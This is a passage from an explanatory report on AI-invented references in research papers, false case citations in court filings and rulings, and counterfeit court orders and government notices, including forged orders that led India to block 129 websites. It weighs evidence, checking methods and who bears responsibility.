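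The teams also measured different things. Topaz and his colleagues compared each reference with the article its number belonged to. If the two didn't match, they searched four databases for the reference and called it fabricated only if none of them listed it. Their validation found that 91% of the references they flagged were correctly flagged, but it did not measure how many fabricated references the method missed, as noted in Practical Neurology. Their count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum for one kind of reference, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate a total without identifying which references are fabricated. The two teams' agreement on timing is better evidence than either number.

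### Conference papers

Smaller studies have confirmed false references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology and found false references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of each year's papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), written for a conference in February 2027, searched papers on computing education from 2021 to April 2026 and confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main American conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

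Estimates of how many papers contain invented references can differ widely, even for the same conference. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that about one in twenty papers at USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. *GhostCite* found an invalid reference in only 0.57% of the papers from that conference between 2020 and 2025. The second figure is lower partly because it includes earlier years. Russinovich and colleagues also count a reference as invented if its title is real but its list of authors is substantially wrong, while *GhostCite* compares only titles.

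Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had real titles but at least some false authors. One gave the title, conference and DOI of a real paper on AI code generation but listed three prominent researchers who had not written it. Any check that looks only at titles, including the one Zhao and colleagues used, accepts such references. They consider these cases relatively minor. The proportion may differ elsewhere, since the sample is small and the search targeted mismatched authors, but it suggests that counts based on titles are too low.

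### How reference checkers work and fail

A reference checker extracts the reference list from a paper, splits each entry into author, title, year and so on, and searches for the title in several databases. It then scores the closest result. One common score is

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes ÷ length of the longer title)

where the changes are those needed to turn one title into the other. Sakai and colleagues required at least 0.9. A 60-character title with five wrong characters scores 0.92 and passes, and one with seven scores 0.88 and goes on the list of suspects. Some newer checkers also compare authors and run a web search on the suspects. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of theirs, RefChecker, at about four cents a paper in one large scan.

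Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong DOIs to works that nobody could find. The percentages below are based on their counts.

| Checker | Problem references missed | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 3% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 6% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 12% | 39% |
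| HalRef | 27% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 45% | 28% |

The references came from only three documents, so the exact figures mean little. The false alarms are still a serious problem because invented references are rare. If 4 references in 1,000 are invented, a checker with HalluCiteChecker's rates would catch about two of them and wrongly flag about 280 real ones. Topaz also called false alarms the hardest technical problem in his audit.

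Some false alarms involve real works that the databases do not list, or list under another title. Zhao and colleagues found this with articles from non-English journals, whose titles are sometimes translated. Others occur when software misreads the page. Sakai and colleagues found that a widely used extraction program sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a list of 50 spanning several pages. The database can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues reviewed 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. The largest group, 229, were correct in the printed paper but garbled in the publisher's data.

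Databases can also lead a checker to accept a false reference. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can acquire an entry once somebody cites it. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a nonexistent paper attributed to a 2024 conference. Forgeries deposited in ancient archives caused the same problem. Requiring three citing records, as Zhao and colleagues did, delays the problem, but an invented reference will still pass once enough authors copy it.

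For now, a flag is only a reason for a person to check the paper. Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence of an invented reference than a single flag. Of the 2,950 papers that Sakai and colleagues' program flagged, only 10% contained an invented reference, but the share was 77% among papers with four or more suspect references.

### Are these just ordinary mistakes?

Authors got references wrong long before language models, and many suspect references today are ordinary errors. *GhostCite* found the same wrong title for a real paper in 16 papers, and the error probably came from a conference website's "cite" button. Denny and colleagues checked 464 suspect references, and 434 did not meet their test for an invented reference. Counting every unmatched reference as invented therefore gives a figure many times too high.

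The objection is weaker against Zhao and colleagues because they subtract the error rate from before ChatGPT. Ordinary mistakes could explain the excess only if they had become much more common in all four archives from about mid-2024. This might happen because databases take time to list new work, which could make references in the latest papers harder to match. A manual audit helps to rule this out. Eight students searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references per archive from the third quarter of 2025. In all four archives, the share that did not exist matched the predicted share to within sampling error. That error is about ten percentage points either way for samples of 100, so the audit could have missed a modest bias, but it would have revealed an excess made up mostly of ordinary mistakes.

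It is harder to prove that a model wrote a particular false reference. Topaz and his colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. An author may also have copied the reference in good faith from Google Scholar, so Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. Still, the rate of invented references on arXiv is higher in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44, where the maximum is 1). This pattern and the timing make language models the most likely main cause of the increase.

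The increase may not last, because models have improved since the data from Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025 and those from Topaz in February 2026. A late-November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That seems premature, since Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

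Better models will not remove the fabricated references already in print. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team finished its audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. In November 2025, a pharmacy journal published a paper that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article and attributes it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. The journal had still not corrected the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

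## Invented authorities in courts and government decisions

Lawyers call the cases and statutes behind a legal argument its authorities. A court ruling that relies on an invented authority may keep a person in prison or cost a company millions, and it binds them until a court sets it aside. A false reference in a journal, by contrast, can stay in print for a year without changing anyone's legal position. A ruling that repeats an invented authority is still authentic, but it is unreliable on that point.

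In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, the invented decisions appeared only in the lawyers' filings. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes how two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. Their filing cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted counterfeit copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

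In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which appeals courts now quote to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

### How a false authority reaches a ruling

Several people can catch an invented authority before a judge relies on it. The first is the lawyer, or the litigant without a lawyer, who asks a model for research or a draft and gets a false citation. If that person files it without looking it up, the opponent may check it, and has good reason to, since a nonexistent case is easy to attack. The judge or a clerk may also check.

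Judges sometimes notice formatting mistakes in invented citations. Charlotin quotes a US judge who could not find a cited case and noted errors in its docket number. The number had three digits after the letters for the case type, while that district uses at least four, and it included the initials "JPM", which belong to no judge there. A model that had learned the local format better would not have made these mistakes, but the judge also searched the court's own files, which would still have revealed the problem.

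An order drafted by the winning side gets fewer checks. The judge may sign it without separate research, and the loser may then have to appeal to correct a mistake. When a judge or official uses a model to draft a decision, the losing side may not see the text until it has taken effect.

A ruling can also pass a false authority on to later readers. A writer in the British magazine Counsel worries about well-meaning judges whose judgments quote invented cases in full. Anyone who searches for the invented case will find a real judgment that mentions it, much as invented papers acquire entries in Google Scholar. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, now put warnings on rulings that cite invented authorities, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Westlaw adds its warning within a day or two.

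### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem in court. It held 712 cases in December 2025, according to Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

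The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, which downloaded the database on 12 October 2026. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 (68%) were American, and the rest came from dozens of countries. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially good because court information is easier to get there, so the 68% partly reflects better coverage.

Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a barrister's list of suspected and confirmed UK cases reached 100 in October 2026. Macintosh Zheng (2026) counted 211 nonexistent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026.

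People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). About 20 entries involve others, including judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. Nobody knows how many filings from each group used AI, so the split does not show that lawyers are more careful. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

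The database usually doesn't record which tool produced the error. Of the 587 entries for American lawyers, only 117 name one. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold specifically to lawyers.

An invented authority enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in writing, the decision becomes public and Charlotin learns of it. He notes that he covers only decisions that address the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger. The database misses false citations that one side quietly withdraws at the other's urging, as well as rulings whose false authority nobody has noticed, which are the most serious case. It therefore can't show what share of false citations goes unnoticed. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged,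 but this is a much smaller problem.

The number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models, and he thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The fall is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases logged for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions that he had only just found. The figures for recent quarters may also rise as he finds more.

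The type of error is changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to spot than a nonexistent case, so part of the fall could be due to courts catching a smaller share of the errors.

### Orders drafted by the winning side

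Three cases from Georgia show what can happen when a judge signs an order that one side's lawyer wrote. In the first, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), a husband had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only through a published notice. His wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

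The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted that order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The wife's side pointed this out on appeal, but the husband's lawyer did not address it. In her own brief, 11 of the 15 case citations were invented or irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases to support her request for legal fees.

The appeals court set the order aside, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allow. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

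The wife had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, and the appellant loses on any point that depends on the evidence. In this case, the court held that the two fake cases rebutted that presumption.

The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026) concerned a woman serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes who had asked for a new trial. An assistant district attorney used AI to draft briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and she did not check the citations. The trial judge issued an order that the prosecutor had largely prepared. It cited several cases that do not exist and others that do not support the points they were cited for.

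The justices raised the citations at oral argument in March 2026 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The prosecutor said she did not believe the citations had been in the version she submitted. Nine days later, she admitted using AI for both the briefs and the proposed order and identified twelve more citations that did not support her arguments.

In May the court suspended her right to appear before it for six months and ordered her to take 12 extra hours of legal training. It also set aside the order refusing a new trial. The trial court must write a replacement order, which neither side's lawyers may draft. The conviction stands in the meantime. The justices complained that the matter had distracted them from deciding the appeal.

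Five weeks later the Court of Appeals of Georgia dealt with another such order in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Berman reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted it. The order misquoted cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and relied on at least one invented case. The appeals court found it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted such a draft and "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of the errors.

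Proposed orders save judges time, and *Payne* does not forbid them. It advises trial courts to review each one keeping in mind that AI may have written it. This is sensible, but it removes much of the time saved, because looking up every case in a draft is a good part of the work of writing it.

### Rulings drafted by judges and officials

In July 2025 Henry T. Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, signed an order that temporarily blocked parts of a state law on diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Mehta lists its errors in *District Judge's Order Reeks of AI*. The order named organisations that were not parties to the lawsuit, put phrases that do not appear in the law in quotation marks, and cited a 1974 appeals decision that lawyers could not find. It also relied on supposed sworn statements from four people who had given none, citing exhibit numbers that belonged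 to other people's statements.

Lawyers for the state's attorney general noticed and asked for a correction within two days. On 23 July Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, which he dated 20 July, and the first version disappeared from the public docket. At the time he declined to say whether he or his staff had used AI.

The replacement also made the docket less useful as a record of the court's orders. Anyone who had kept a copy of the first order could no longer find it there, so an order that a federal judge had signed would have looked counterfeit.

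India has produced the most far-reaching rulings on the subject. The Supreme Court of India case *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) arose from an insolvency tribunal's decision in Mumbai to let a bank's case against a company go ahead. The tribunal cited six judgments. The appeal tribunal listed all six in its own decision and upheld the Mumbai tribunal's decision. A lawyer for one of the company's directors then told the Supreme Court that the judgments were fake.

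The judges looked up each citation and found nothing for three of them. A fourth led to a case with a different name, and the paragraph quoted from it did not exist. The last two correctly cited real judgments, but the quoted paragraphs were not in them. The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited any of these, and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. In July 2026, nearly two years after the first tribunal's original ruling, the Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the case back to that tribunal.

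Two months later the same court applied this ruling to a government decision in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (Supreme Court of India, 2026). A senior customs official in Surat had fined a man for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones. The fine was about 425 crore rupees (4.25 billion), or $45 million according to *India's top court scraps $45m customs penalty over AI-hallucinated cases* (Patel, 2026).

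The High Court of Gujarat upheld the fine in January 2026. The man's lawyers then argued before the Supreme Court that AI had produced several of the judgments and articles cited in the customs order. The Supreme Court checked them and found that some did not exist and others did not support the points they were cited for, which the government's lawyer did not dispute. The court set aside the fine and the High Court's ruling without considering whether the man had misdeclared the diamonds. A different officer of the same rank will decide the case again.

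In February 2026 the High Court of Gujarat criticised a tax commissioner's order that seemed to rely on AI-generated citations, according to TaxGuru. In August it heard a case brought by a firm, Faiz Enterprise, over the cancellation of its tax registration. One of the judgments the tax officer cited did not exist, and two others had the wrong citations and dealt with different issues, according to Kanoi (2026), in *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*.

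The officer, who was still on probation, admitted drafting the order with AI and apologised. The state offered to reconsider, and the court set the order aside, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026).

In both the insolvency case and the customs case, the first appeal did not expose the false authorities. Appeals are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because a judge may concentrate on the points that the parties dispute, and the parties won't dispute that the cited cases exist if neither side has looked them up.

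### Should one false authority undo a ruling?

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India declared that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Courts must set it aside even if only "an iota" of such material entered the process, and even if the material did not affect the result.

A strict rule is defensible because an appeals court can't easily tell how much an invented case influenced a judge, and a judge who did not read the authorities may not have thought carefully about the rest of the case. The rule also gives every tribunal a strong reason to check citations. But it lets a party who deserved to lose start again, at the other side's expense, because of one bad citation. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin said that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they are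 right on the merits. Under the Indian rule, a correct judgment in their favour could be set aside if it repeated one of their invented citations.

*Shahid* rests on the narrower ground that both cases in the order were fake, which left the appeals court no reasoning to review. Some courts are less forgiving of the losing side. The title of an earlier note by Berman refers to a litigant who forfeited the right to complain that a court had relied on fictional cases. It seems better to set a ruling aside only when its result depends on the invented authority, although the appeals court must then do reasoning that the first judge should have done.

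The phrase "no decision" also goes too far if taken literally, because a person could then ignore any ruling that contained a fake case without asking a court first. In *Mata*, Castel warned that a future litigant might defy a ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. In practice, though, the Supreme Court of India formally set aside the tribunals' decisions and told both parties to leave things as they were until the new ruling.

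### Policies and reports

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026), a survey for the news site Rest of World, describes five incidents in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. One involved South Africa's draft policy on AI, a document that does not decide individual cases.

Government policy documents face fewer checks than court filings because no opponent has a direct interest in disproving them. But a draft policy binds nobody, so a government can withdraw it without reopening a judgment. The harm is less direct. If a ministry defends a rule by citing a study that does not exist, the public can't judge whether the rule has any basis, and other officials may copy the reference because a government published it.

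### Who is to blame

Courts mostly blame whoever signed the document. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings, in a passage of *Mata* that the Court of Appeals of Georgia quotes. The Supreme Court of India calls it misconduct for a lawyer to cite AI-generated precedents without verifying them, and a serious lapse for a judge to rely on fake ones. It says the cause of hallucinations is a matter for engineers and scientists.

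The best argument for this view is that checking citations takes little effort. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free website where anyone can look up a citation and see the case it belongs to. Its service for software developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million others, according to Hicks. A similar check for Indian law would have exposed four of the six authorities in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. The other two were correct citations with invented paragraphs, so someone would have had to open the judgments to catch them.

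Penalties vary widely. By Vaquill AI's count, 116 of the 587 entries for American lawyers record a professional sanction, such as a suspension. Among entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, although these figures include both fines and the other side's legal fees.

Courts tend to punish evasion more severely than the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty had she been more forthcoming. But some judges are lenient. In a bankruptcy case before the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what he called "an astonishing number" of errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

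It is hard to tell whether these penalties deter anyone. Entries for American lawyers kept rising through 2025 and 2026 despite heavy publicity, but AI use was probably rising too. A few lawyers repeat the offence after a warning. Scientific American describes one in Alabama who promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited more at the end of his next sentence.

Critics of the tools reply that such lapses are predictable. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed 114 cases involving American lawyers for Stanford CIS (2025), is especially concerned about people who cannot afford a lawyer. In a passage Willison quotes, she calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by free or cheap AI tools. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that the way people use chatbots still encourages them to assume a polished answer is correct.

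Employers may share the blame. Axios cites a study that found service workers failed to check AI output mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. In a footnote, the Supreme Court of India describes how a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons, a large British law firm, accepted an invented quotation from a statute and the supervising partners missed it. When the English High Court asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation that its software had also produced.

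In *Payne*, the majority admonished the whole district attorney's office because the prosecutor had filed on its behalf. Two justices dissented on that point, reasoning that a district attorney has to be able to trust her staff and that this one had already apologised, disciplined the prosecutor and promised new rules.

Both sides are partly right. If Charlotin is correct that better models explain most of the recent fall, then blaming only the user ignores the quality of the tools, which developers can improve. But a lawyer's signature is supposed to assure the court that someone has read the cases, however good the model is. The argument about tools is much stronger for people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a judgment or where to look one up. None of the rulings described here imposed anything on the maker of a tool.

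Judges and officials are harder to hold to account than lawyers. Discussing the Mississippi order, the law professor Christina Frohock told reporters that a lawyer can't demand an explanation from a judge the way a judge can from a lawyer. In the customs case, the Supreme Court of India left any discipline to the authority that had appointed the official.

In August, the High Court of Gujarat went further and made any breach of the state tax department's instructions on AI punishable as contempt. The department had issued the instructions two days before the ruling, for every officer who uses AI to prepare a decision. Officers must verify each judgment, rule or notification in an official source and check that the judgment is still good law. If the AI tool has paraphrased a judgment, they must also find the original paragraph and copy it into the order. This should catch invented paragraphs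 that a simple search for the case would miss.

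## Counterfeit court orders and government notices

A counterfeit record names a court or ministry that did not issue it, whereas a ruling that relies on an invented case still comes from the judge who signed it. ChatGPT wrote counterfeit opinions for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, but the judge who received them already had reason to doubt that the cases existed, a warning that most people who receive a counterfeit don't have.

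Some of the known cases began with fraudsters, who will try to get around any safeguard. Others began with people who meant no harm, such as someone making a joke or reading in a hurry, and a reminder may be enough for them.

### A joke and an apology

On 16 February 2023 a screenshot spread online in which the Chinese city of Hangzhou appeared to announce that it would end its driving restrictions based on number plates on 1 March. A resident had asked ChatGPT for a "news report" about the end of the restrictions and shared its replies with a group on the messaging app WeChat, according to Sixth Tone's *A ChatGPT Gag Gone Wrong, a Police Probe, and a Sheepish Apology*. Ma (2023) explains in *Abolition of driving restrictions 'fake news' created by ChatGPT* that friends and neighbours then reposted the text without knowing where it came from. The police had to respond to the rumour, and the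 resident apologised to the group.

The text was easier to believe because drivers were already waiting for an announcement. The city had suspended most of the restrictions in December 2022 and had said that they would resume in February, depending on traffic. The text gave a date and three reasons. The resident had asked for a news report, not an official notice, but people were calling it a notice by the time the screenshot had left the group.

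In July 2025 Chinese news outlets reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had apologised to an actor whom its chatbot had linked to a corruption case. The company had not announced any apology. The chatbot had apparently generated it in conversations with users, and it reportedly cited a court judgment that does not exist.

The apology was not a counterfeit record in the sense used here, because a company is not a public authority, but the judgment it cited was an invented reference. The mistake is still instructive. A model can produce a corporate apology the same way it produces a court order, by continuing a familiar form, without anyone at the company approving the text. Yet a reader might reasonably expect a company's own chatbot to reflect what the company has announced. Unlike the people fooled by the Hangzhou text, who had not seen the conversation, some journalists in this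 case seem to have known that a chatbot was involved and wrongly assumed it could speak for the company.

### Frauds in an official's name

On 4 August 2026, police in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, India, announced three arrests over a fake government contract. According to IANS's *Gujarat* (2026), the men told a maker of "bio-green" plastic bags that the city's Civil Hospital wanted to buy 2,000 of them. They allegedly sent purchase orders, tender forms and staff identity cards with false signatures and seals. The company paid 960,000 rupees (about $10,000) for certificates and fees that the sale supposedly required. That came to 480 rupees per bag, so the company presumably hoped the certificates would lead to more government work.

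A police officer said that the main suspect had used ChatGPT to prepare the purchase orders and confirmation letters. The men also set up a false hospital e-mail account, posed as hospital officials on video calls and, police say, visited the company's office. The main suspect had spent about three years with consultants who help firms sell to the government, so he knew which certificates to mention and could probably have written a passable purchase order himself. The police suspect that the group cheated six victims, and a model may have made it quicker to prepare new papers for each.

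Amar Ujala's *एमपी: एआई से बने फर्जी सरकारी आदेश वायरल* (2026) reports that false orders made with AI circulated in Madhya Pradesh, another Indian state, in November 2026. They declared that the towns of Pipariya, Bareli and Pichhore had become the seats of new districts. The state election commissioner exposed them as forgeries. A new district usually brings offices and jobs to its main town, so many residents would have been glad to believe the news. An order on social media only has to look right long enough for someone to forward it, whereas the Ahmedabad papers had to convince one company through repeated dealings.

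### The blocking of 129 websites

In the most serious known case, India's Department of Telecommunications acted on two forged court orders within six weeks. The department licenses internet providers and tells them which websites to block, sometimes because a court has ordered it. For example, a genuine letter dated 3 March (Department of Telecommunications, 2025) enclosed an order that the Delhi High Court had made three days earlier, and told all providers to block 24 websites listed in the order. (High Courts are the highest courts of India's states and territories.)

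In 2026 somebody used this routine to get forged orders enforced. Daily Pioneer's *India blocked 129 betting sites on two forged high court orders*, which relays a Reuters investigation, reports that the department received an e-mail at 8:59 pm on Sunday, 19 July, from someone who claimed to be a lawyer. The e-mail enclosed what looked like a Rajasthan High Court order. On 21 July the department told providers to remove the 34 betting websites listed with the order.

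The second order was dated 14 August and carried the name of a judge of the Allahabad High Court. Another supposed lawyer sent it on 22 August, and on 2 September the department told providers to block 95 more websites. The order had the court's logo, a seal and a QR code, but the code led to an unrelated web page that showed only the case number.

Neither order appears in the online records of the court it names. In *Uttar Pradesh Police Register FIR After Fake Allahabad High Court Order*, Mehta reports that the number on the second order, Writ-A No. 30480 of 2026, did not match any case in those records. The department could also have caught the forgery from the case title, which named a "Director General (DoT Cyber Law)" as the party being sued. DoT is the department's own abbreviation, and a department that is a party to a case can normally expect to hear about it before the court rules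 and can ask its own lawyers about it.

The department followed some procedure. Its published correspondence shows officials discussing the requests and asking for an "action taken report". A superior can use such a report to confirm that staff carried out an order, but not that the order is real. Providers also complied, and they had even less reason for doubt because the instruction reached them in an authentic government letter, with the counterfeit order enclosed.

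The department also put both orders on its own website, where they stayed for months. This gave readers more reason to trust the orders than the department had when it received them by e-mail, but it also made it possible to discover the forgery. On 30 October, a Reuters journalist who had seen the second order on the site asked the Allahabad High Court whether it was genuine. The court's staff found no record of it and on 6 November filed a complaint with the police, who opened a case of forgery and cheating against unknown persons. The registrar of the Rajasthan High Court told Reuters that the other order "appears to be fraudulent" and was not on the court's server.

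Reuters published its findings on 11 November. Two days later the department told providers to restore access to the 95 websites at once, without giving a reason, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans Court Order Verification Mechanism After 129 Betting Websites Were Blocked*. The instruction did not cover the 34 websites blocked in July, and the department has not explained why. One possible reason is that only the Allahabad court is known to have gone to the police. Reuters' *Modi summons telecom secretary over website takedowns, sources say* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office summoned the telecom secretary, the department's most senior official, on 14 November. One of the two forged orders was still on the department's website that day.

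The reversal was correct, even though it restored access to 95 gambling websites in a country where online betting is illegal. The only stated basis for the block was an order that no court had made. If the department had another power to block the sites, it could use that power openly and let the owners contest it.

### The contempt dilemma

At a later meeting between ministries, the attorney general questioned the department about acting on fake orders. According to Free Press Journal, the department argued that the telecom secretary could face contempt proceedings if officials ignored a court order, but that they would block websites wrongly if they obeyed a forged one.

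Indian law treats wilful disobedience of a court order as contempt, but spending a morning checking whether an order exists is hardly disobedience. The risk of contempt therefore does not explain why nobody seems to have asked the courts. The department had time to check, since it took two days to act on the first order and eleven on the second. The Rajasthan registrar answered a journalist's question by e-mail and would presumably have answered a ministry's.

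Officials are more likely to obey a forged order than to hold back a genuine one, because they risk punishment for holding back a genuine order, while the harm from obeying a forged one falls on the website owners. In this case the owners were running illegal businesses, so they were unlikely to go to court and ask to see the order. A forger who picks such targets avoids the owners with the most reason to check.

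Officials and reporters worried that the same method could work against a lawful website, and someone had already tried something similar. Daily Pioneer reports that in early November the social media company X told the Delhi High Court it had received forged notices in the name of the Delhi Police. The notices asked X to block the accounts of two civil rights organisations, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Software Freedom Law Centre. Unlike the betting sites, these groups work on internet rights and know how to challenge a blocking order.

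### Did AI write the forged orders?

Reuters could not establish who had made the two High Court orders or whether they had used AI. On 15 November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran nevertheless stated as fact that AI had made the orders, and credited the report to Reuters. Reuters' English report from the previous day mentions AI only in a paragraph about invented precedents in other cases. Someone may have confused the two subjects while translating or editing.

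The orders themselves give little evidence of whether a language model or a person wrote them. Their language and seals looked right, but the case number was false. One would expect this from a language model, which reproduces stock phrases well but has no way to work out a serial number. A human forger would also copy the phrases and make up a number, because no real number exists for an order that no court made.

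Correct phrasing combined with a false number is only weak evidence that a language model wrote a forged order. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all forgers use a model, and that this combination appears in 90% of the forgeries made with a model and 80% of those made without one. Finding it should then raise the probability that a model wrote the order from 50% to only about 53% (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40)). A clue helps to identify the author only if it is much more common in one kind of forgery than in the other.

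Better evidence that a language model wrote a document has to come from outside the document. In Hangzhou the resident had recorded his whole exchange with ChatGPT, which leaves little room for doubt. In Ahmedabad the police named the tool after arresting the man who they say used it, though courts don't have to accept their account. A denial by the supposed issuer is weaker evidence than either. The Madhya Pradesh election commissioner could establish that the district orders were forged, but that does not show what software, if any, was used to write them.

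This makes counts of "AI forgeries" weak evidence about how common they are. A count will be too high if editors call any polished forgery AI-made, which they have an incentive to do because AI makes a forged letter more newsworthy. It will be too low if successful forgeries stay hidden. The Indian orders came to light because the department published them and a journalist wrote to the court. If a bank or a school keeps a forged order in a private file, it may never be seen by anyone who would check it with the court.

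The unit for counting these forgeries is unclear, since the Indian case could count as one incident, two forged orders or 129 blocked websites. None of these numbers gives the share of counterfeits that the department failed to catch. It accepted two, but nobody has published how many it rejected.

### Forgery before language models

People were sending forged court orders to technology companies well before ChatGPT. In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021), the American law professor Eugene Volokh documented dozens that people had sent to Google to remove unflattering pages from its search results. Google often honours an order that finds a page defamatory, even when the law does not require it to. Volokh could study the forgeries because Google sends copies of many removal requests to Lumen, a public archive. His total is a minimum because Lumen does not receive every request.

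Those schemes closely resemble the Indian one, and none of them depends on a language model. Someone with no official position passes on what looks like a court's decision. The recipient has little stake in the website, and its owner gets no chance to object until the page is gone.

Other forgers have posed as the police. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were sending fraudulent emergency data requests from hacked American and foreign government e-mail accounts. Police send genuine ones to obtain a customer's details without a court order when someone's life may be in danger. A company that receives such a request is under pressure to answer quickly, and a real government address is likely to reassure it more than good drafting would. Language models were already widely available, but the FBI's warning was about stolen accounts.

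Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen and Flux, and examined the results as a document examiner would. The models could imitate a document's general look but failed to reproduce the structure and physical detail that an examiner looks for. Genuine cards and passports are made with special materials, inks and printing methods, each of which leaves its own texture. Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of AI forgeries that can withstand forensic examination.

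He also looked at two underground services that sell images of false identity documents, one of which advertises its use of "neural networks". Both seem to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, with AI in at most a supporting role. This suggests that forgers' advertising is not reliable evidence of what AI can do.

Vinogradov's study is qualitative, with a few illustrative examples, and image models have improved since January 2026. Its findings also apply poorly to court orders, because an order e-mailed as a text file or scan has no special ink or plastic to examine, even if it is genuine. The Indian forgeries did not have to get past an expert. Vinogradov mentions reports that documents from one of the underground services passed financial companies' identity checks, even though an expert could have found the flaws.

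### What models add

A forger who wants an official to act needs a convincing text, a convincing appearance, a way to deliver the document, and some knowledge of how the office will handle it. Language models mostly help with the text. A patient forger could always learn the style of courts and ministries from the many genuine documents they publish, and so seldom found the text the hardest part. In Ahmedabad, experience of government purchasing probably helped more than ChatGPT did. In the website case, the forger knew or guessed that the department would accept a court order from a stranger's e-mail account.

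The argument that models do make a difference is mainly about cost. Leaving aside the risk of prison, a forgery is worth attempting if

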